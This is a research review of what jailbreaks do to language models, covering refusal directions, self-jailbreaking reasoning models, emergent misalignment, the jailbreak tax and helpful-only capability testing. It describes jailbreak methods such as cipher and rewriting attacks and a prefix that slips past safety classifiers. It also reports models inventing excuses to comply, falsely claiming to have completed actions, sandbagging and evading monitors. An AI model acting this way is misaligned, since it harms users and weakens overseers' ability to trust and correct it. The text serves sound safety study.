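Zhao and colleagues found that assistants can still represent a request as harmful while complying with it. Kabir and Tiganj tested for something similar by asking the jailbroken models to judge harmful requests without answering them. The models rated how far each request violated policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how much usable harmful guidance an answer would contain. To avoid problems with badly formatted replies, Kabir and Tiganj offered lettered options and took the rating from the model's probabilities for each letter.

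The models jailbroken by reinforcement learning gave nearly the same ratings as the original assistants. They rated the requests as violations that a safe assistant should refuse, but complied when asked directly. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the ratings sharply in both model families. Abliteration lowered them somewhat in Qwen and hardly at all in Llama.

The collapse after supervised fine-tuning is hard to interpret. In the first version, those models also scored 23.4 and 11.4 on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge where guessing would earn about 25. A model that can no longer handle lettered options will fail a lettered test of harm recognition whether or not it still recognizes harm. Asking it to sort harmless items, such as fruits and vegetables, in the same format would help show whether the problem is the format or harm recognition.

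Kabir and Tiganj also tested whether the models would act on what they recognized. They added an instruction to consider whether the request was unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse it, then give only a final answer. The table shows the harmfulness score with and without this instruction.

| Version | Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Qwen | 4.54 to 4.29 | 4.99 to 1.53 |
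| First | Llama | 4.83 to 4.78 | 4.98 to 2.56 |
| Revised | Qwen | 4.8 to 4.1 | 5.00 to 1.00 |
| Revised | Llama | 4.9 to 2.5 | 5.00 to 2.70 |

In both versions of the paper, the two retraining methods produced Qwen models that responded very differently to a reflection instruction. These few sentences made the model trained by reinforcement learning behave almost as safely as the original, but barely changed the model trained on harmful answers. In the revised Llama results, reflection reduced the score by about the same amount after supervised fine-tuning (2.4 points) as after reinforcement learning (2.3), although Kabir and Tiganj still describe its effect on the supervised models as negligible.

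The Qwen result is good evidence that reinforcement learning left the model's ability to refuse in place. It is weaker evidence that the model is still an assistant, because some base models, such as Pythia 12B, also refuse when the prompt encourages them to. Giving the reflection instruction to the pretrained Qwen model would show how much of the drop requires post-training.

### Activations and repair

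The researchers then compared the models' activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They used two measures of whether the same pairs of prompts produce similar activations within each model, rather than comparing activation values directly between models. By both measures, the models trained by reinforcement learning stayed closest to the original assistants and diverged mainly in later layers. The models trained on harmful answers diverged most, and did so throughout the network.

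Models trained with reinforcement learning on a single category of harm, such as deception or violence, still averaged about 4.6 out of 5 across 16 categories, with privacy as the main exception. Their activations also resembled one another's more than the original assistant's. The training seems to have taught a general readiness to comply that depends little on the topic.

In a further experiment, Kabir and Tiganj tried to repair the models by restoring the refusal direction. With $v$ as that direction scaled to length one, they measured how far the activation of the original assistant and that of the jailbroken model pointed along it, $\alpha_{\text{orig}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{jail}}$, on the same prompt. They then changed the jailbroken model's activation $h$ to

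$$h'=h+\lambda\,(\alpha_{\text{orig}}-\alpha_{\text{jail}})\,v.$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the activation the same component along the refusal direction as the original assistant's and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. This restored many refusals in the abliterated models, some in the models trained by reinforcement learning, and almost none in the models trained on harmful answers.

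The repair's success on abliterated models is unsurprising, since it restores what abliteration removed. The models trained with reinforcement learning, however, had kept much of the original refusal signal and complied anyway, so the training must have changed how later processing responds to that signal. Chua and colleagues saw something similar with PAIR, a prompt-level attack under which Llama complied while its refusal direction was active.

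### Similarity to which base model?

Kabir and Tiganj conclude that the models jailbroken by reinforcement learning show "remarkable similarity to the base model". By "base model" they mean the chat models they started from, so the finding supports the view that jailbreaking removes the assistant's refusals rather than returning it to its pretrained state. The evidence is clearest in Qwen.

The comparison did not include a pretrained checkpoint, though both models have public ones. Adding one would probably change little for the models trained by reinforcement learning, which have stayed close to the assistant. It would be much more useful for the models trained on harmful answers, which moved far from the assistant, because distance from the assistant does not show whether they moved toward the base model.

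An assistant already resembles its base model before it is jailbroken, so the jailbroken model's similarity to the base should be measured against the original assistant's. If supervised fine-tuning increased that similarity, the model moved toward the base, while a decrease probably reflects damage or something new. Test scores also need a comparison with the base model. A GSM8K score of 9.1 could come from a model that has lost the skill, or from one that can still calculate but no longer answers in the expected form. Running the base model on the same prompts would show whether it fails in the same way.

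The models trained by reinforcement learning falsely claimed to have completed actions. Neither a return to base-model behavior nor the loss of refusals explains this. The reward favored answers that appeared to comply, so the models may have learned that claiming to have completed a task earns a high reward. There is no particular reason to expect such claims from a model that has only stopped refusing.

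### Reasoning models that argue themselves out of refusing

Training can also jailbreak an assistant unintentionally. In *Self-Jailbreaking* (ICLR 2026), Yong and Bach gave 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak in the prompt, to nine chat models that developers had trained further to reason at length about mathematics, science or code. These reasoning models gave harmful answers 60% to 95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the models they were trained from.

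In many cases, the written reasoning contained a made-up excuse, such as that the user might be a security professional or a curious student, or that the question was hypothetical, although nothing in the request suggested this. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking because the excuses resemble those that people put in jailbreak prompts. They could not find phrases typical of these excuses in the public training data of one affected family, s1.1, which was trained to reason on only 1,000 examples.

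The models could still identify harmful requests. In over 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the reasoning correctly described the request as harmful or illegal before giving an excuse. When Yong and Bach asked three of the reasoning models to classify the same requests, the models labeled 95% to 99% of them unsafe.

To test whether the excuses mattered, the researchers studied 102 cases from s1.1-7B. They computed one direction for compliance and another for perceived harmfulness from the activations of the Qwen chat model that s1.1-7B was trained from, then measured s1.1-7B's activations along both. After a typical excuse, the compliance score rose by 3.1 and the harmfulness score fell by 2.9. When they had the model rewrite the sentence until it contained no excuse, the new sentence hardly changed either score. Pushing activations back toward perceived harmfulness after an excuse also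 restored many refusals, so the excuses seem to help cause the harmful answer.

Excuses are only part of the cause, however, since they appeared in between 20% and 60% of the successful cases, depending on the model. The compliance score of s1.1-7B was also already high at the end of the request, before the model had written any reasoning. The reasoning training apparently made the model more compliant in general and also gave it a way to override its remaining objections.

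Yong and Bach use "base model" for the model before reasoning training. For s1.1-7B, that is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is already instruction-tuned, so they did not measure a return to pretrained behavior. The behavior they describe doesn't look much like such a return either, because the models address the user's request, reason about whether to help and give an organized answer. They look like assistants with weakened refusals and one additional habit, inventing a harmless purpose for a harmful request.

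A retrained model can keep making excuses for harmful requests in its reasoning even after it starts refusing them again. When Yong and Bach included 50 examples of safety reasoning in the training, the new model refused over 95% of harmful requests and reasoned as well as before. About 37% of its safe answers still followed reasoning that contained such an excuse.

### Emergent misalignment and the jailbroken control

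In all of these cases, the model complies with harmful requests. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported a model that did nearly the reverse. It mostly refused harmful requests but gave malicious answers to innocent questions. They called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans describes how researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on simple programming requests from apparent beginners, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer never mentioned. They then asked the model neutral questions unrelated to programming, such as what it thought about humans and AIs. Some of its answers said that AIs should enslave humans, expressed admiration for Nazis or gave dangerous advice without warning of the danger.

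The model answered this way only some of the time. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives the original rate as 20% on eight questions that the researchers chose because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions that they fixed in advance.

Several control models helped to identify the cause. One was trained on secure code, and another on the same kind of insecure code, but given to users who had asked for it for a legitimate reason. Neither became noticeably misaligned, so training on code was not enough by itself, even when the code was insecure. The misalignment seems to have come from the undisclosed harm to the user.

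A third control tested whether the insecure-code model was simply jailbroken. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to accept harmful requests and gave it the same tests. The jailbroken model gave essentially no misaligned answers to the eight neutral questions. The insecure-code model gave such answers, but it mostly refused harmful requests. The two models also differed on tests of truthfulness and of unethical behavior in text-based games. Zheng-Xin Yong notes in *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"* that the insecure-code model is less safe overall even though it refuses more.

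This is strong evidence that refusing harmful requests and having benign intentions are separate in a model, since each can fail without the other. But the comparison between the two models is not quite even. As Yong notes, 98% of the jailbroken model's training examples were harmless, and only 2% showed the assistant complying with a harmful request. The harmless examples would have helped preserve its ordinary behavior, whereas all of the insecure-code model's examples showed harmful conduct. Evans gives this as a reason the misalignment spreads, since nothing in the training rewards the model for staying aligned elsewhere.

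A second comparison, by Wang and colleagues, avoids much of this problem. They tested a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained as an assistant and rewarded for answering every request. On 44 questions, it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, all in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it wasn't malicious in general. After fine-tuning on incorrect advice about subjects such as health or car maintenance, it became broadly misaligned, about as much as ordinary GPT-4o did after the same fine-tuning. Lacking refusals is therefore not enough to make an assistant emergently misaligned.

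### Emergent misalignment in base models

Evans reports that base models trained on the insecure code showed the same kind of misalignment as chat models, and more of it when both took the same test. The questions had to be formatted like the training data, because the base models otherwise replied with more code. This suggests that emergent misalignment is more than the loss of post-training, since base models have had none. Evans concludes that the effect doesn't depend on reinforcement learning from human feedback, contrary to some versions of the Waluigi effect.

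Schreiber and Goldstein tested both kinds of model more fairly, using 240 unfinished sentences that either could complete, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then measured the gap in alignment between the copies on a ten-point scale. The DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-30B base models each showed a significant gap in one of two training runs.

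For DeepSeek-V3.1, the average gap was 1.8 points in the base model and 3.7 in the chat version. About half of the effect therefore appeared in a model with no post-training to undo, though this is a rough estimate from only two runs. Some of the remaining difference could come from the chat version losing its post-training.

Schreiber and Goldstein lean toward that explanation. Models that were better aligned at the start tended to fall further (a correlation of −0.60), which they take as a sign that fine-tuning erodes existing alignment. They also caution that better-aligned models may just be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind. A simpler possibility is that models with low starting scores had less room to fall.

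### The case for a return to base

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) makes the most direct argument that emergent misalignment is a return to the base model's behavior. Unlike most jailbreak research, the study includes a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Giordani compared it with its chat version and with a copy of the chat version trained on insecure code.

The first comparison used a malicious answer to a question about what the model would wish for. The pretrained and insecure-code models assigned similar probabilities to the words of this answer, while the chat model assigned much lower ones. After "I wish I could", the chat model strongly favored words such as "help", and the other two spread their predictions over a wider range of words, including "control" and "erase".

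These similarities don't show that the two models would write similar answers, because a base model gives some probability to almost any plausible character's words, including a villain's. A wider spread of predictions is also ambiguous evidence, because further fine-tuning can make a narrow assistant more varied without returning it to its base model.

For the activations, Giordani defined an alignment direction at each layer as the chat model's average activation minus the pretrained model's:

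$$v_l=\mu_l^{\text{chat}}-\mu_l^{\text{base}}$$

The insecure-code model lay close to the chat model along this direction in early layers but moved toward the pretrained model in deeper layers. Giordani considers this the strongest evidence that the training eroded alignment.

Measuring along a single direction can't establish that, because it ignores movement in every other direction. Suppose the pretrained model is at 0 along that direction, the chat model at 10 and the insecure-code model at 4. The insecure-code model appears to have moved more than halfway back toward the pretrained model. But if it has also moved 20 units at a right angle, it is 20.4 units from the pretrained model and 20.9 from the chat model, so it resembles neither. Giordani's measurement would be the same with or without this sideways movement.

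Another weakness is that Giordani measured these activations on the insecure code itself, which the third model had learned to write. Any changes there may reflect its new programming habits and may not carry over to questions about humans or wishes. Measuring the full distances between the three models on answers to neutral questions would be a better test. Until someone does that, the misalignment that insecure code adds to base models is stronger evidence against a complete return to base than Giordani's results are for one.

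### How well the effect replicates

Later studies confirm emergent misalignment but find it less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but of 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both training runs. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, training on insecure code causes it only in versions specialized for programming. However, Schreiber and Goldstein saw it in one run of the general-purpose Llama 3.1 70B.

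Fine-tuning on bad advice causes misalignment more reliably than fine-tuning on bad code. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned on the sentence-completion test. This is partly because the test includes questions about safety and harm, which are much closer to medical advice than to programming.

The timing of misalignment is also uncertain. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment from insecure code usually appeared late, after the models had learned an average of 93% of the programming task, so stopping early could often prevent it. Evans describes a gradual rise, with the insecure-code and secure-code models already differing early in training. The findings may differ because Evans tracked the probability of misaligned answers, which can reveal a small change, while Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the first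 statistically significant drop in a score.

The broadest replication, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, November 2026), fine-tuned eight open chat models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, leaving out test questions on the same subject as the training data. Its "base" models are the chat models before this fine-tuning. It reports each change as a share of the largest possible increase, so a model that deceived in 50% of cases before fine-tuning and 70% after would score 0.4.

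Deception rose by 0.33 to 0.64 in seven of the models. Average refusal rates changed little, from a fall of 6 percentage points to a rise of 4. The original contrast with jailbreaking thus also appears in newer models, though an average over 13 datasets could hide larger changes in opposite directions.

Training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions in this study, but it increased discriminatory answers by 0.18. A test that used only those questions would have missed this increase.

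Some of what these studies measure may be damage from retraining. Domingues and colleagues found that answers became less coherent in nearly every model, by up to 27 percentage points. Ministral 3 14B, which showed the largest overall rise in bad behavior, also scored almost 7 points lower on tests of ability. The eighth model, Qwen3.8 27B, hardly changed, possibly because the fine-tuning method left part of its unusual architecture untouched.

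The studies disagree about whether larger models are more susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein found that they were, with a correlation of 0.67, while a newer study by Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship. But Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation depends on models with more than 200 billion parameters, and the largest model in the newer study has 70 billion.

### New traits or another persona

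Emergent misalignment is the clearest case of retraining producing behavior unlike that of either the assistant or the base model. Neither the original assistant nor a helpful-only model answers idle questions with plans to enslave humanity. A base model could write such an answer if the text called for it, but training it on insecure code makes it do so more often.

Whether a retrained model's malice counts as a new trait depends on whether the trait is the malice itself or the tendency to show it. The malice was probably available from pretraining. Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature, for instance, comes from the base model's activations. They also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score for each answer and no malicious text to imitate. They suggest that this training draws on something the model already represents. Some of the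 resulting reasoning models named another character in their chains of thought, such as a "bad boy" or DAN, the persona from a well-known jailbreak prompt.

On this evidence, the best description is that another persona the model already had has become part of its default behavior. The false claims of completed actions by Kabir and Tiganj's models fit the narrower idea of a new trait better, since they help earn reward and don't seem to belong to any particular character.

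The persona does not fully replace the assistant, and further training can hide the persona. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment from an insecure-code model, as far as their test could detect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained an insecure-code version of GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Only 0.1% of its answers to ordinary questions were then misaligned, but misaligned answers sometimes came back when the system prompt resembled the original programming data.

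## How well jailbroken models perform

An assistant that has lost only its refusals should answer a forbidden question as well as it answers a permitted one. A model that has reverted to its base model's behavior should do only as well as that base model, and a damaged model could do worse than either. Accuracy can therefore help distinguish these hypotheses, but only if researchers can tell which answers are right.

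### Why harmful answers are hard to grade

Few people have the expertise to judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, so researchers have often counted any answer that isn't a refusal as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed how misleading this can be in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They tried to reproduce a published success rate of 43% against GPT-4 for an attack that only translates requests into Scots Gaelic, but most of the full answers were empty or incoherent.

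They then wrote a test, StrongREJECT, with 313 forbidden requests whose answers a person with internet access could check. A language model grades each response by the formula

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

StrongREJECT gives a refusal a score of zero. A compliant but vague answer, rated 0.25 for both specificity and convincingness, gets 0.25. Counting non-refusals would record the same answer as a complete success. On 1,361 responses that people had also rated, searching for refusal phrases overestimated harmfulness by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.01 for StrongREJECT.

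Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks were making answers worse, and tested this in two settings where they expected no refusals. They applied 37 jailbreaks to forbidden requests and gave the resulting prompts to Dolphin, a chat model whose developers had retrained it to remove its safety training. They also gave GPT-4o harmless multiple-choice questions with the same jailbreaks applied. In both experiments, the jailbreaks best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to lower scores the most. The removal of refusals cannot explain these drops, so the altered prompts must have caused them.

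A convincing answer can still be wrong. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) collected 154 answers from models that had chosen to respond to a harmful request with deliberate errors instead of refusing. StrongREJECT's grading method passed 95.5% of them as successful jailbreaks. Wu and colleagues' own method, which checks each step of an answer against web sources, still passed 42.2%. They did not verify that every answer was wrong, so some of these passes may be correct. When they applied their method to answers that earlier benchmarks had labeled successful, it rejected 22.1% to 51.0% on three of the four benchmarks.

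Graders also miss errors in the order of steps. Wu and colleagues rearranged harmless how-to instructions so that some steps came before others they depended on, and StrongREJECT's verdict changed in only 1.5% of cases.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) nevertheless found that StrongREJECT agreed well with human labels on two datasets. JADES, the best of the six graders the paper compared, wrongly passed at most 5.8% of answers on either dataset but passed 79.2% of Wu and colleagues' deliberately wrong answers. A grader can probably agree with human labelers and still miss false details, because the labelers may miss them too.

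Deliberate errors also make harmful requests a poor test of ability. An assistant that gives a wrong answer on purpose still has some of its caution, but it would score like a model that doesn't know the answer.

### The jailbreak tax

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided the grading problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They used 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity-related biology, and some harder competition mathematics. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse questions on one of these subjects, either by forbidding the subject in the system prompt or by fine-tuning the models on refusals. With either method, the 70-billion-parameter model refused more than 95% of mathematics problems. A smaller Llama 3.1 model, fine-tuned in the same way, kept its ability on other subjects.

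Nikolić and colleagues also wanted to test a developer's own safety training. They had GPT-4o rewrite math problems so that, for example, the characters counted bombs instead of apples, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the rewritten problems. The strange wording alone might have made the problems harder, so they wrote a second version of each about something odd but harmless, such as unicorns. They kept a problem only if the model could solve the harmless version.

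They then jailbroke the models and measured how much accuracy was missing from the answers. They called the loss the jailbreak tax:

$$\text{tax}=\frac{\text{accuracy before refusal training}-\text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{accuracy before refusal training}}$$

The second accuracy includes only the questions the jailbroken model answered, so a jailbreak can fail often and still have a low tax.

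Before any refusal training, Llama 3.1 70B solved 93.9% of the GSM8K problems. Nikolić and colleagues then told it to refuse mathematics and attacked it with a method in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the first one answers. On the problems the jailbroken model answered, its accuracy was 91% lower in relative terms (the "jailbreak tax"), which works out to about 8.5%.

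Some other jailbreaks reduced accuracy far less. A system prompt instruction canceling the ban had no effect on accuracy. Fine-tuning the model on correct answers to the forbidden questions preserved most of its ability, unlike some of the harmful fine-tuning in Kabir and Tiganj's experiments. Many-shot jailbreaks also barely reduced accuracy. But translation attacks and a more elaborate form of rewriting each reduced it by more than 40% on the hardest competition problems. Across attacks, how often a jailbreak succeeded had no clear relationship to how much it reduced accuracy.

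Two features of the method make individual figures less certain. The first accuracy covers all the questions, but the second covers only those the model answered, which may be easier or harder than average. This matters most for the many-shot attack, which succeeded on fewer than 20% of the biology questions in one test. Rewriting a question may also change the problem, and the model could then be correctly solving a different one. In some versions of the attack, Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model to leave the question unchanged, but it may not always have done so.

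Some of the mistakes, though, were plainly errors in reasoning. One problem was to find how much more one worker earned than another after a series of raises. The jailbroken model wrote out a detailed solution but applied the raises incorrectly and got 7 instead of 20.

Most attacks reduced accuracy about as much on the 405-billion-parameter Llama as on the versions with 8 and 70 billion. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26% of its accuracy on the rewritten problems, even though two of the attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time. The loss did not consistently increase with problem difficulty. The rewriting attack reduced accuracy by over 80% on the hardest competition problems, but by even more on grade-school ones.

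These results also help explain a disagreement with Souly and colleagues, who found that attacks using a second model to rewrite or argue for a request produced some of the most useful answers. Their grader scored how specific and convincing an answer was, and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem can be both. A small mistake also matters more in mathematics than in most open-ended requests.

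### Is the loss a return to base-model ability?

Nikolić and colleagues measured the tax against the ordinary chat model as it was before they taught it to refuse mathematics or biology. They did not test the pretrained models, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the developers' own report, gives GSM8K scores for pretrained models of the same three sizes, which allows a rough comparison. The last column of the table shows what the tax would be if a jailbroken model performed only as well as its base model.

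| Model size | Chat model, GSM8K | Pretrained model, GSM8K | Tax implied by a return to base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 82.1% | 57.2% | 30% |
| 70 billion | 93.9% | 83.7% | 11% |
| 405 billion | 95.1% | 89.0% | 6% |

If jailbreaks returned the 70-billion-parameter model to its base, every successful attack should lower its accuracy by about 11%. Instead, the loss ranged from nothing to 91%. The model was more accurate than its base under the least damaging attacks and far less accurate under the most damaging one. If jailbreaks returned models to their base, the loss should also fall steeply as models get larger, since the gap between chat model and base model narrows, but the measured loss stayed high.

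The performance loss depends heavily on the attack, so distortion by the prompt fits the evidence better. A prompt that buries the question in a story, or translates it into a language the model reads less well, makes the question harder for any model. Attacks that leave the question unchanged reduce performance only slightly, as the assistant-minus-refusal hypothesis predicts.

The comparison is rough because the two sets of scores come from different prompts. Base models usually need worked examples to answer in the right form, and their scores could be much lower without them.

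No published study appears to have given the base model the same questions under the same jailbreaks. Such a test would show whether a prompt that removes 91% of the assistant's accuracy also removes as much of the base model's, which would mean the prompt itself causes the loss. It would also show which questions each model gets wrong. Two models can both score 84% and fail on different problems, but a jailbroken assistant that had returned to its base should tend to fail where the base fails. Most models tend to fail on the same hard problems, so researchers would need to compare this overlap with the overlap between the base model and an unrelated model of similar accuracy.

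### Newer models

In May 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that the jailbreak tax, the drop in performance a jailbreak causes, had become much smaller on the company's most capable models. They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which hide the request in a cipher, to multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. They tried ten ways of asking, both with and without a jailbreak, and kept the best score in each case, because an attacker would look for the wording that gets the best answers.

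When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort lost an average of 7.7%. The table gives accuracy without a jailbreak and the average accuracy with one.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% to 39.1% | 83.3% to 68.5% | 92.4% to 87.3% |
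| WMDP Bio (biosecurity knowledge) | 82.2% to 55.1% | 88.5% to 82.4% | 89.9% to 87.8% |
| VCT (virology) | 47.9% to 32.7% | 71.9% to 63.8% | 71.9% to 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% to 37.5% | 68.5% to 64.5% | 66.7% to 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios (planning DNA cloning) | 57.6% to 39.7% | 75.8% to 62.7% | 97.0% to 73.2% |

Most of the remaining loss in Opus 4.6 comes from the cloning questions. On the other four tests, its average loss is about 3.5%. The cloning questions are long, and putting them into a cipher makes them much longer. The typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to them, compared with 1,300 to 2,300 on the other tests.

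Much of the improvement seems to come from better decoding. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and models that decoded a question successfully were much more likely to answer it correctly. Jailbreaks that use no cipher reduce performance only slightly from Claude Sonnet 4 onward. One of the least damaging attacks searches automatically for a prefix that gets past the separate classifiers that screen Claude's conversations. It lowered Opus 4.6's performance by just 2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the loss is small because the prefix leaves the question unchanged, so the model can ignore the prefix.

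This seems to contradict Nikolić and colleagues' finding that larger models lose as much performance as smaller ones, but the two studies used different attacks. More capable models are better at decoding ciphers. None of Zhu and colleagues' jailbreaks needed a second language model to rewrite the request, which was the method that reduced performance most in the earlier study. If rewriting removes part of the question, even a more capable model can't restore it. The performance loss has therefore shrunk for ciphers and fixed templates on Claude models, but it is unclear whether it has shrunk for rewriting attacks or for other developers' models.

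The Anthropic study used harmless questions that the models would have answered without a jailbreak. Its results show how much the altered prompts reduce performance, but not whether ability also changes when a model gives an answer it would otherwise have refused. Nikolić and colleagues tested models that did refuse without a jailbreak, and their least damaging attacks barely reduced performance, so any further loss from overcoming a refusal is probably small.

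### Longer tasks

Jailbreaks still seem to reduce performance more on tasks that take many steps. Across all the models, Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, where reasoning helps most, and 12.0% on WMDP Bio, where it hardly helps. They call the link to reasoning suggestive because they had only five tests. They also cite Guo and colleagues (2025), who found that models able to translate a cipher accurately still struggle to reason in it.

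In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues had Opus 4.6 work as an agent on 30 open-ended biology tasks, searching the web and handing parts of the work to copies of itself. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak, and nine jailbreaks lowered that score by an average of 40%. The losses ranged from 1.7% for a simple letter-substitution cipher to 75.6% for an attack built on a long pattern of examples. The experiment used a helpful-only version of the model, so here too the loss came from the prompts and not from removing refusals.

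The 40% figure depends heavily on the setup. In the cipher attacks, the agent was told to write all its reasoning and its instructions to the copies in cipher, since a monitor could otherwise read the work and block it. It stayed in cipher for only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns. A more careful attacker might lose less accuracy, but an agent that stayed fully in cipher might lose more. AgentHarm, an earlier test of jailbroken agents, found little loss of ability, but Nikolić and colleagues point out that it covered only one jailbreak.

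## What the answer means for threat models and defenses

Before releasing a model, a developer tries to estimate the worst that someone could do with it. Refusals can fail, so part of that work is testing a version that doesn't refuse. What a jailbreak does to the model determines which version is a good stand-in for a jailbroken assistant.

### What to test under each hypothesis

Evaluators who test only the base model risk underestimating a jailbroken assistant, because the mildest jailbreaks that Nikolić and colleagues tried left Llama 3.1 70B more accurate than its base model. If jailbreaks did return an assistant to its base model, evaluators could test the base model instead, and its knowledge from pretraining would limit what an attacker could get. Such a model might recall dangerous facts when given worked examples in its prompt, but it would probably be poor at using tools or carrying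 out a long plan.

If a jailbroken assistant is just the assistant minus refusal, the right stand-in for it in a safety test is a helpful-only model with everything an ordinary user's assistant would have, such as web search, code execution and time to reason. This model may be somewhat more capable than an assistant jailbroken with a prompt, because it avoids the jailbreak tax, the loss of capability that a jailbreak can cause. The test would then err on the side of caution by overestimating what the jailbroken assistant can do.

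A helpful-only model is a poor guide to what another persona might do, because it still serves the person asking. A hostile character could deceive that person or harm others without being asked. Evaluators can approximate such a character by giving the model a hidden goal and observing how well it pursues it. In similar tests for the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. Astra went undetected when it deliberately underperformed on evaluations, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out assigned sabotage. These tests show how much a hostile character could do undetected, but not how often a jailbreak would produce one.

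If jailbreaks create new traits or damage, evaluators have to test the altered model itself rather than a stand-in. Testing a helpful-only model would not have revealed that Kabir and Tiganj's reward-trained assistants falsely claimed to have completed actions. Evaluators would also need to test each method of altering a model separately and include harmless requests in each test.

### Helpful-only models in current practice

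Developers mostly test as if a jailbroken assistant were the same assistant without its refusals. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* from SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates models for biological risks, uses "railfree" for a helpful-only model that also runs without the developer's external safeguards.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the reason for using such a model. Refusals tended to lower the model's scores in expert testing, in trials of how much it helps people, and in automated tests related to known biological weapons. Anthropic therefore took several of these scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. The human testers generally used it with web search, research tools and extended reasoning. Biology experts gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, which means that it saves an expert meaningful time and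 fills gaps in neighboring fields.

The helpful-only snapshot differed from the ordinary model in more than its refusals. It still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks, although Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Testers also reported overconfident plans and errors of scale. The ordinary model had some of these faults too, but Anthropic says they may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version. If these faults make the helpful-only version less capable than the released model, testing it could make the released model look less dangerous than it is.

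For some abilities, evaluators can learn almost nothing by testing the ordinary model. Anthropic reports that the fully trained Claude Opus 5 refused a test of running online influence campaigns. The helpful-only version took part but fell well short of what an autonomous campaign would require. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range Anthropic associates with a higher tier of risk, but Anthropic calls that result inconclusive because the test appears saturated and its targets were simulated people.

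Besides using helpful-only models, OpenAI tests the ordinary model and then recalculates its score, counting every refusal as correct. The table shows both scores for GPT-6 Astra on four biology tests, along with the expert score that OpenAI uses as a warning level.

| Test | Score | Refusals counted as correct | Expert level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
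| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The adjustment matters most on the tacit knowledge test, where it moves Astra from below the expert level to above it. That test has 60 questions, so the figures correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out, which would give Astra 38 out of 44, or about 86%, still above the expert level. Counting every refusal as correct gives an upper limit for that run, but better tools or further training could raise the model's score further by improving the answers it did give. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model could do.

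OpenAI also tested a helpful-only Astra on harder biological prediction tasks. It scored 0.35 on a task about protein function, where the ordinary model scored 0.40, and 0.45 on a task about how viruses interact with their hosts, where the ordinary model scored 0.42. On a third task, where lower scores are better, it scored 12.58 and the ordinary model scored 13.13. The differences are small and go in both directions, as one would expect if the two versions have much the same abilities and differ mainly in what they refuse.

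OpenAI offers selected organizations Daybreak Blue, a configuration that permits more defensive cybersecurity work. With it, Astra completed 92% of a set of tasks that involve demonstrating a security flaw, compared with 2.4% without it. The lower score reflects what the ordinary configuration allows and is a poor measure of the model's skill.

### Is a helpful-only model a full-strength test?

In the comments on *base llms refuse too*, one evaluator argued that eliciting a model's full abilities requires fine-tuning it to share the attacker's goal. Another commenter agreed that a good evaluation has to notice refusals and get past them, but replied that this doesn't require fine-tuning. They saw fine-tuning as useful for a separate purpose, bringing out stronger capabilities.

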